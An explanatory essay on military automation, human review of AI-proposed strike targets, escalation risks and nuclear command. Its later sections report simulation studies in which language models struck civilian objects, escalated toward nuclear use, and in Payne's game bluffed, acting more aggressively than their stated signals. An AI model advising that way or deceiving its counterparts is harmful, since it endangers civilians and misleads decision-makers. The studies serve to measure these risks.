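In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board the aircraft. On 2 April, another unit reacted to a false missile track, and its interceptors killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

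An earlier disaster happened for nearly the opposite reason. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed and received its civilian identification code. But crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, reported a fighter diving towards them. The Navy's investigation concluded that they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected.

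Telling crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the *Vincennes* crew failed to notice what its instruments already showed. The displays gave the aircraft's altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising, so an operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped more than a warning about automation bias. Supporters of decision-support systems can fairly add that software could have flagged the contradiction between the reported dive and the recorded climb.

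### How long a reviewer has

The average time for checking a target follows from the number of reviewers and the number of targets:

minutes per target = 1,440 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets per day

With 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 20 reviewers on duty throughout would have about 29 minutes per target, and five would have about seven. If two people had to check each target separately, these times would halve. Over the rest of the first month in Iran, the pace fell to roughly 400 targets a day, which would give 20 reviewers about 70 minutes per target. The actual number of reviewers is not public.

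In seven minutes, a person can read a file and look at a picture, but can't order and receive a new satellite image. But the calculation assumes that people review targets as fast as the force strikes them. They don't need to do that for a building that has stood in the same place for years, and the staff could have checked the Minab site weeks before the war.

More time also helps only if the file contains a clue. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and that reviewers catch 30% of the errors. That leaves 70. If every error is equally easy to spot, a second reviewer who also catches 30% would reduce the number to 49. But suppose instead that 60 of the errors are invisible in the file, as when the only picture is too old to show a playground, and that each reviewer catches 75% of the other 40. One reviewer still catches 30 errors, but a second adds very little:

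| Check | Errors left if all are equally visible | Errors left if 60 are invisible in the file |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 70 | 70 |
| Two reviewers | 49 | about 63 |
| Three reviewers | 34 | about 61 |
| One reviewer, plus new pictures that make half of the invisible errors visible | – | about 48 |

In the right-hand column, one reviewer with new pictures does better than three who share an old picture. The numbers are invented, but Minab resembles the case of the three reviewers. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite pictures would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

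### Language models that propose strikes

Someone can correct a factual error such as a stale record, but a language model may also propose a target that its own information shows to be civilian. Drinkall tested this in 90 simulated crises across three regions, in which language models played the governments and chose actions over many turns. Drinkall recorded how often the models struck civilian objects and how many civilian casualties their chosen strikes would cause.

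All three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, targeted civilian objects, in 16.7% to 66.7% of runs depending on the model. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per run and Gemini 0.90. The models' strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on, with their average casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

A reviewer would have to stop about 74% of Llama's civilian strikes to bring them down to Gemini's average without review. Choosing a better model may therefore protect civilians more than adding a person to check a worse one. Harm also rises gradually, so a reviewer who compares each proposal with the previous one may not notice how much it has increased overall.

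Drinkall tested general-purpose models and did not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates should not be applied to today's systems. They provide a baseline, though, and an army could run the same kind of test on each model before using it in a targeting platform. No human reviewed the models' choices in the simulations, so the study does not show how many of the civilian strikes a person would have stopped.

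### Making approval a real check

The simplest remedy is to show reviewers where each piece of information came from and how old it is. At Minab, a note that the picture was seven years old might have prompted someone to ask for a new one. If CNN's sources are right, though, officials saw alerts about old data and proceeded anyway. Officers learn to click past warnings that appear too often, as they soon would if 600 files in 1,000 carried one and only ten of those sites had changed use. It would be better to reserve the most prominent warnings for signs of change, such as a new wall, and to let files that are merely old expire automatically.

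Explaining the machine's reasoning to the reviewer is less promising. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. A reviewer needs evidence against the recommendation as well as the reasons for it.

A second check works best when it uses different data from the first. Comparing each military site with public maps and websites, which software could do, would probably have flagged the school. After the strike, Palantir added features to detect inconsistencies and facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

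These features suggest that an automated check was technically feasible, which matters because the law requires feasible precautions. But officers could also trust the features too much. If they wrongly assumed before the upgrade that Maven would flag old records, they may now assume that it catches all of them. The upgrade therefore strengthens the case for keeping a human team with its own sources, like the one Central Command had reduced to a single person.

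Reviewers also need practice at finding errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airport security services address this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. A headquarters could similarly insert false target files, such as ones based on old records of buildings that have since become clinics. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. If they caught 15 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between 19% and 44%.

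Planted errors need a safeguard, because a false file that slipped through could lead to a real strike. They should stay in a separate queue unconnected to any weapon, or carry a code that the weapon's software rejects. Planted errors also test only the kinds of mistake their designers have thought of. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who experienced automation failures during training checked an automated aid more thoroughly, but the training did not completely solve the problem of people checking too little.

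A limit on pace would give reviewers time to use what they know. If a force decides that each target needs 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can review 960 a day, while five can review 240. Targets that might escape before review would need an exception, with commanders required to record why each one was urgent. Attackers also have an interest in striking many fixed targets at once, before the enemy can move its forces. They can still do so if they finish the reviews before the war starts.

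Faster strikes may achieve less than commanders hope. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Central Command had reportedly gone through most of its target list in Iran, but the war continued.

Human review does not help if reviewers cannot refuse a recommendation. Analysts are under pressure to approve, because they have to explain a delayed strike at once but may never hear about a wrong target they approved. Commanders could reduce this pressure by letting any reviewer suspend a target that is not urgent, and by requiring a named officer to give written reasons for overruling the reviewer. If reviewers rarely refused targets and also missed most of the errors planted to test them, commanders would know that approval was a formality. A low refusal rate alone would not prove this, since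 the targets might be good.

People should also be able to refuse a whole category of targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. A rule requiring a pause could have suspended every target with similarly old evidence that day, before most of the month's 13,000 strikes.

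## Escalation: how automated forces can widen a conflict

Pausing after a grave mistake can protect civilians and also help prevent escalation, because it gives the enemy some reason to believe that the strike was a mistake. An enemy who thinks it was deliberate may retaliate on a larger scale, and the war may grow even though neither government wanted it to.

### Kinds of escalation

A conflict escalates vertically when it becomes more intense, for instance because one side uses a new kind of weapon or attacks targets it had spared. It escalates horizontally when it spreads to new places or draws in other countries. A single act, such as bombing a supply port in a neutral state, can do both.

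Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. It is inadvertent when an intended act crosses a line the actor did not see. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, gives the example of Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, after which Britain declared war. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act. In August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

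A threat of retaliation may deter a government from escalating deliberately, but it cannot prevent escalation caused by a faulty sensor or by a government that does not realise an act is escalatory.

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, rising from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. The ladder helps planners compare options, but it implies that both sides rank actions the same way and that escalation is always deliberate. In Bosnia in 1995, however, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for an attack on air defences simply because they suited the job. Serb leaders saw the campaign's first use of these missiles as a major escalation.

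The economist Thomas Schelling studied how adversaries communicate through their actions. Putting bombers on alert can signal resolve, and calling them back can signal a wish to stop. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A government may instead raise the risk that events will escalate beyond its control. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together, one of whom steps closer to the edge to frighten the other. The tactic works only if the adversary notices the move, understands it and can still back down.

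### Lawful strikes that escalate, and unlawful ones that do not

An early-warning radar on an empty hillside is a lawful target, but destroying it could provoke a nuclear strike. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that if NATO destroyed Soviet radars and hunted the submarines that carried nuclear missiles during a conventional war, Soviet leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming and fire first.

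A radar-seeking munition such as the Harpy would attack this radar if its signal were in the target library. Military lawyers would have no reason to remove the signal, because the radar is a lawful target. Someone else therefore has to check the library for lawful targets that would alarm a nuclear power if attacked.

An attack can also be unlawful without escalating a conflict. Suppose an artillery battery shells a village without checking whether any soldiers are there, as both armies in the war have done for months. The attack may be a war crime, but neither government regards it as an escalation.

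### Five ways automation could make escalation more likely

The first danger is that weapons may react faster than people can consult one another. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a 2018 article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, discusses the worry that combat will become so fast that people in or on the loop become liabilities. A force that fears it will lose if it is slow then has a reason to remove them. CNAS thinks this fear is especially strong at sea, where the fleet that fires the first effective missile salvo usually wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race to develop military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

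Opposing systems may also trigger each other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of "flash wars", a term that recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). Suppose a patrol drone is programmed to identify any radar that locks on to it by turning towards the source. Suppose also that a ship's defences lock on to any aircraft that turns towards the ship, and fire if it keeps coming. Each rule might pass every test on its own. But if the drone turned towards the ship to avoid a storm, the ship would lock on, the drone would keep coming to identify the radar, and the ship could fire within seconds. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some trades, but nobody has comparable authority over two opposing armies.

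*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an adversary's signals, especially signs that it wants to de-escalate. The Cuban missile crisis shows what could go wrong. On 27 October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. American officials had agreed beforehand to destroy the missile site responsible if this happened. President Kennedy decided to wait, but a system programmed with the agreed rule would have fired.

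People misread signals too. *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014) describes a simulated fight over islands between China and an American-Japanese alliance in which each side misjudged the other's likely response. Machines also make it harder to send clear signals. If a pilot follows an intruder without firing, the intruder can see restraint, but the same behaviour from a drone could mean restraint, a wait for orders or a broken link.

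Automated forces create uncertainty about whether an act was intended. Suppose a drone crosses a border and circles an air base. It may have followed orders, strayed off course or been hacked. Its owner can say that it malfunctioned, but a government that had sent it deliberately would say the same. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built this problem into a crisis simulation played by language models, in which only one side knew that an act was accidental. Ambiguity can also be useful, because a government that does not want a fight can accept the excuse and do nothing.

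Finally, governments may take more risks with machines than with people. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) describes a 2016 survey experiment in which researchers asked experts and members of the public about sending drones or crewed aircraft into disputed areas, shooting them down and retaliating for their loss. According to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, almost 70% of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory. Respondents didn't have to live with the consequences of their answers, so the figure may overstate what governments would do, but it fits the common view that drones make it easier to start using force.

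### How small errors build up

A simple model shows why speed matters. Two sides exchange blows, and each means to answer in kind. But each perceives the other's blows as 20% larger than they were, so every reply is 20% larger than the blow before it. If *F* is the force of the first blow, the force of the *n*th reply is:

force of reply *n* = *F* × 1.2ⁿ

After ten replies, the force is about six times that of the first blow. This takes 100 seconds if each reply takes ten seconds, and two and a half days if each government consults for six hours before replying. The force grows just as much in the slower exchange, but somebody has a chance to notice the pattern, count the damage again or telephone the other side.

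The table shows how restraint changes the result.

| How the sides reply | Force of the tenth reply, compared with the first blow |
|---|---:|
| Both match what they perceive | 6.2 times |
| One side matches what it perceives, and the other answers with 80% of it | 2.0 times |
| Both answer with 80% of what they perceive | 0.66 times |
| Every reply is 20% smaller than the blow before it | 0.11 times |

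The second row suggests that one side can slow the spiral considerably without an agreement. To stop the spiral by itself, that side would have to hold back more, answering with about 69% of what it perceived to cancel both sides' errors.

Some evidence suggests that people make this kind of error. In a 2003 experiment by Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues, pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers, each trying to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by about 38% each turn because people feel their own push less strongly than someone else's. Governments may have a similar bias for a different reason, which is that they know their own losses in detail but see the enemy's only from a distance.

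A computer that measured blows accurately would avoid the error, which is a fair argument for automation. But if its designers set it to assume the worst when sensor data were unclear, it would make the error every time that happened. The model also leaves out much of what stops real conflicts, such as fear, ammunition shortages and leaders who decide that a matter isn't worth a war.

### What happened in RAND's wargame

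RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame where players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment.

That kind of signal could go unnoticed outside a game. CNAS points out that an observer cannot readily tell whether a drone is flying autonomously or under remote control. A commander might therefore accept a higher risk of losing control to send a message that the enemy never receives. Even if the commander announced that the drone was flying autonomously, the enemy might not believe it.

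The wargame was an exploratory exercise with imagined technology, so it shows a plausible way for a conflict to escalate but not how likely that is. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder. The exercise is still useful because the players lost some control over a conflict they were trying to manage.

By contrast, *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues from history that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Incidents may escalate a crisis, but leaders usually still choose whether to fight. CNAS accepts that few major wars have begun by accident.

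This is a strong reason not to expect every collision between drones to start a war. It is weaker evidence about forces that could fight a serious battle before leaders heard of it, because leaders in the historical cases had time to decide how to respond. Even a battle that fast might end with the loss of a ship and not lead to war. The larger danger is that so many people die in the first minutes that leaders feel unable to stop.

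### How losing a drone can calm a crisis

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. Relations were already tense because the United States had left the Iran nuclear agreement. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said that Iran had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American aircraft nearby. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

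That explanation is plausible and fits both governments' accounts, though leaders may have had other reasons to avoid a war. The case also counts against automating retaliation, because minutes before the planned strike, a person asked how many people it would kill.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has studied such losses more systematically. In the experiment for *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), teams were assigned at random to respond to the shootdown of either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Governments send drones and pilots on different missions, so a comparison of real incidents could confuse the effect of the aircraft with the effect of the mission. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot, a logic he calls "remote-controlled restraint". An earlier article, *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), explains that much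 previous work had asked whether drones make it easier to start using force, and had paid less attention to what happens after an enemy attacks one.

Some players preferred a crewed bomber to a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked to send both. It is unclear whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond to a lost drone in the same way.

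In MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says drones create new rungs on the escalation ladder. A government can shoot down a drone to show anger without killing anyone, and the other government can choose not to retaliate. CNAS likewise calls uncrewed systems a possible stabilising "half-rung". In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, and the two countries did not go to war over it.

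Whether drones reduce the overall risk of escalation depends on how many more incidents they cause. Suppose crewed flights lead to ten shootdowns over several years, each with a 5% chance of starting a wider conflict. The chance of at least one such conflict is about 40%. If each drone shootdown carries only a 1% risk, but governments fly so many drones that 60 are shot down, the chance is about 45%. Lin-Greenberg could therefore be right that each drone incident is less likely to escalate, even if those who fear that drones encourage military adventures are right that the total risk rises.

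These studies also concern the loss of a machine, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill people. If a drone sinks a patrol boat and kills sailors, their government has little reason to react more calmly just because the drone was uncrewed.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might automate a weapon because an automatic response is frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

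They tested the idea with two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and with 117 members of Parliament. All read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In another, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Sometimes Putin kept the final decision on whether to launch, and sometimes a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

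In the first public sample, people put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the threat was automated. When it was automated, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11% when Putin kept the decision. The second public study used milder wording about the computer's final say. People still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

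Members of Parliament thought a launch about equally likely in both cases, at roughly 39%, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates, or thought that a computer with nuclear weapons would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

The results don't establish that such a threat would work. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. They also answered alone, without allies, military advice or the anger that an invasion would cause. But the experiments show an incentive that safety engineering does not remove. A government that wants to seem dangerous may see the risk of losing control as an advantage, and if its opponent thinks the same way,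 both may deliberately give up control.

### Rules of engagement that slow things down

Commanders can restrain automated forces through their rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may use force. Each restraint gives something up.

Air defenders already use a default called "weapons hold", under which they fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The same default would stop autonomous weapons from starting a battle because of a suspicious manoeuvre. However, it may let the enemy fire first, which is a serious risk for a fleet that a single salvo could cripple. A commander might accept this risk on a peacetime patrol but not after the enemy has started firing.

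A defence-only mode lets a weapon destroy incoming missiles but not the ship or aircraft that launched them. This prevents many exchanges of fire from escalating, since shooting down a missile usually kills nobody. But an attacker whose launchers are safe can keep firing until the defender runs out of ammunition. The mode also has to exclude crewed aircraft as targets, because shooting one down by mistake could be as escalatory as an attack.

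Limits on autonomous weapons near borders reduce the risk that one will strike the wrong country. But if commanders keep these weapons ten kilometres from a border, an enemy can put rocket launchers with a range of 30 kilometres inside that strip and fire from there. The commanders would then need crewed aircraft or individually approved strikes to stop the launchers.

A system could also make small replies by itself but need a person's approval for larger ones. In the model above, if approval were required for any reply more than twice as strong as the first blow, the fourth reply would be the first to need it, less than a minute into the exchange. If each human decision took 30 minutes, the remaining seven replies would take three and a half hours instead of 70 seconds. Even if only one side used this rule, the exchange would pause whenever that side had to approve a reply.

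During those 30 minutes, a mobile launcher may escape or fire again. An enemy who knows the threshold can also make many attacks just below it. Designers could count the total force used over a day as well as the size of each reply, but a large enemy attack might then use up the allowance when the defender most needs it. A delay is easier to justify for striking back than for shooting down a missile, because retaliation can usually wait.

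Being able to recall a weapon lets a government call off an attack after launch. Like supervision, recall depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam, and transmissions may reveal where the weapon is. The weapon also needs either a safe place to destroy itself or enough fuel to return, which reduces its range. If the weapon continues its attack when the link fails, leaders may be unable to stop it after agreeing to a ceasefire.

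Political leaders may impose such limits themselves. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects senior American policymakers to restrict autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. Waiting for human approval would be less of a disadvantage in a blockade than in a missile battle, because a blockade moves more slowly.

### Hotlines and agreements about incidents

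A hotline lets leaders or commanders explain an accident, but only if the other side answers. CNAS reports that the United States and China had not been using military links like those that helped Washington and Moscow defuse crises. China seemed to treat contact as a reward for better American behaviour, although there were signs of progress at the highest levels by early 2024. An enemy can also use a call to stall for time. A hotline is little help in a 100-second exchange of fire unless the weapons stop while people talk.

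Rivals use confidence-building measures to reduce mistrust by sharing information or following common rules, usually without limiting how many weapons they own. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. It reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

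CNAS wants the United States and China to extend their existing agreements to uncrewed craft. Its proposals include common radio frequencies, a signal that a craft is out of control, zones without armed drones, and a promise not to blind navigation sensors. It favours rules about things outsiders can check, such as a drone's position, speed, lights and broadcasts. Outsiders cannot readily check a drone's instructions for using force in an emergency.

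Such rules have military drawbacks. A drone that broadcasts its position cannot hide, and one that signals it is out of control gives the other side a chance to seize it. CNAS therefore proposes letting either side suspend most of the measures, which makes them easier to accept but less dependable in a crisis. Either side may also treat the other's violations as grounds for escalating.

Agreements can limit the damage even when they fail to keep the peace. India and China had promised to restrain their forces along their disputed border, but their troops fought deadly clashes there starting in 2020. CNAS suggests the agreements may have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

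Safety rules may be useful even if only one side adopts them. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop exercise in which experts considered such rules for drones and uncrewed ships and concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt them even if China refused or cheated. The crisis was invented, but the conclusion fits the exchange model, in which restraint by one side cut the final force from six times the first blow to two times. The drawback is that the enemy learns how the restrained side will behave and may exploit it.

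### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

These commitments matter because a person can doubt a warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system signalled an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not report it as a real attack. An automatic launch system with the same data might have started a nuclear war.

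The main argument against relying on people is that a surprise attack could kill them before they order a response. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that fast and stealthy missiles were leaving so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated system. But a country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so it has less need for a fast response. The argument for automation is stronger for a country whose few missiles are all in places the enemy knows.

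A promise of human control also does not specify which person has control or what that person decides. The Soviet Union's semi-automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, monitored radiation, ground shaking and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. A government could operate such a system and still promise human control, because the officer made the final decision. But the officer's authority to start a nuclear war would have depended on an automated judgment that the leaders were dead.

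Software can also influence the decision without making it. Jensen and colleagues note that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks, using AI to help interpret information, includes nuclear command and communications. Better software might catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss, but it might also present one so convincingly that nobody would doubt it as Petrov did.

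More connections may give hackers more ways in. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how emerging technology affects nuclear crises. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many players who could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. A government that suspects a hidden weakness in its own network may therefore be tempted to delegate authority or automate its response, which would undermine the promise of human control.

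Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state was keeping its promise. Under an earlier arms treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable test exists for AI. A state could invite observers to an exercise in which officers approve each simulated launch, then switch on different software the next day.

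The commitments also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An autonomous conventional weapon could still destroy an early-warning radar, and the human leader in control of the nuclear arsenal might then have only a few minutes to guess what would come next.

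## Language models as advisers in a crisis

A leader with only minutes to interpret an attack, or an officer preparing that leader's options, might ask a language model what to do. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Researchers have tested this kind of advice by putting models into invented crises to see which course of action they choose or recommend. The tests don't address whether models should control weapons. Payne, who ran one of the largest, remarks that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But because of automation bias, a model's bad advice could still influence the people who make those decisions.

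### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, the same model played eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes, while another model summarised the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that the crisis was simulated.

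Each action received a severity score: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without an attack, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear strikes in about 0.2% of their actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. GPT-4-Base, which had no training in safety or following instructions, chose them in about 7% of its actions and justified one with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

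An average escalation score can be misleading because a model with a lower score may use nuclear weapons when a higher-scoring one does not. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and never used violence, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 and sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took mildly escalatory actions far more often, and five non-violent steps add as much to the score as one nuclear strike.

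For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 national security experts, who formed 21 teams and advised an American president in a game about a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated similar teams in the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. With so few human teams, though, the study could have missed some real differences.

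In the first half of the game, the models were more likely than the experts to escalate. GPT-3.5 more often allowed a new AI weapon to fire by itself, and GPT-4 more often used it to pick targets automatically. But both were also more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated players also hardly argued with one another, which is a weakness in an adviser because staff discussions are supposed to bring out objections.

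### Payne's nuclear crisis game

These models are now several generations old. In February 2026, Payne published results for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models lead two invented nuclear powers in a contest over territory. Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces its intended move, which Payne calls the signal, and privately chooses its actual move, the action. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. These range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gives the models descriptions of the options but not the numbers used to rank them.

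Comparing a model's signals with its actions shows how often it bluffs. At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At levels from a nuclear test to limited nuclear use, however, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Across all levels, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75% of the time and Gemini's 50%.

The table gives the share of games in which each model crossed each nuclear threshold.

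| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7% is a single case. The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high because they cover every action ranked at or above limited nuclear use, including threats to destroy cities, even if nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Payne counts three such threats.

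Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine were open-ended. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold every time. Claude won fewer games with a deadline (two of six) than without one (six of six).

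GPT-5.2's opponents also failed to predict the change in it, which matters because forecasting the enemy's next move is part of an adviser's job. Near the end of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the grounds that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines also had more desperate stories. One told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another said that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Running the same story with and without a time limit would show how much the deadline itself matters.

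The two cases of all-out war in GPT-5.2's column came from the game's accident rule, which gives any nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Some of the paper's notes describe these outcomes as choices, but its main text makes clear that they were accidents. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of the game about striking first.

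This makes GPT-5.2 look less reckless, but it does not make its advice safe. A country that stops one step short of all-out war has no margin for accidents. If each nuclear-level turn carries a 10% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident over five such turns is 41%.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

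### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues asked much simpler questions in August 2026, but far more of them. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. The rest cover arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. They changed the country and added certain sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

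In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state to take one of five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force rather than using it. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

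A model's answers on one subject were a poor predictor of its answers on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of answers, more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. Buyers who tested only its behaviour in crises would miss the arms control result.

The nuclear share also depended on which country the models advised. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But if planners use a model to predict an enemy's behaviour, and it exaggerates how aggressive that enemy is, its predictions could persuade them to strike early.

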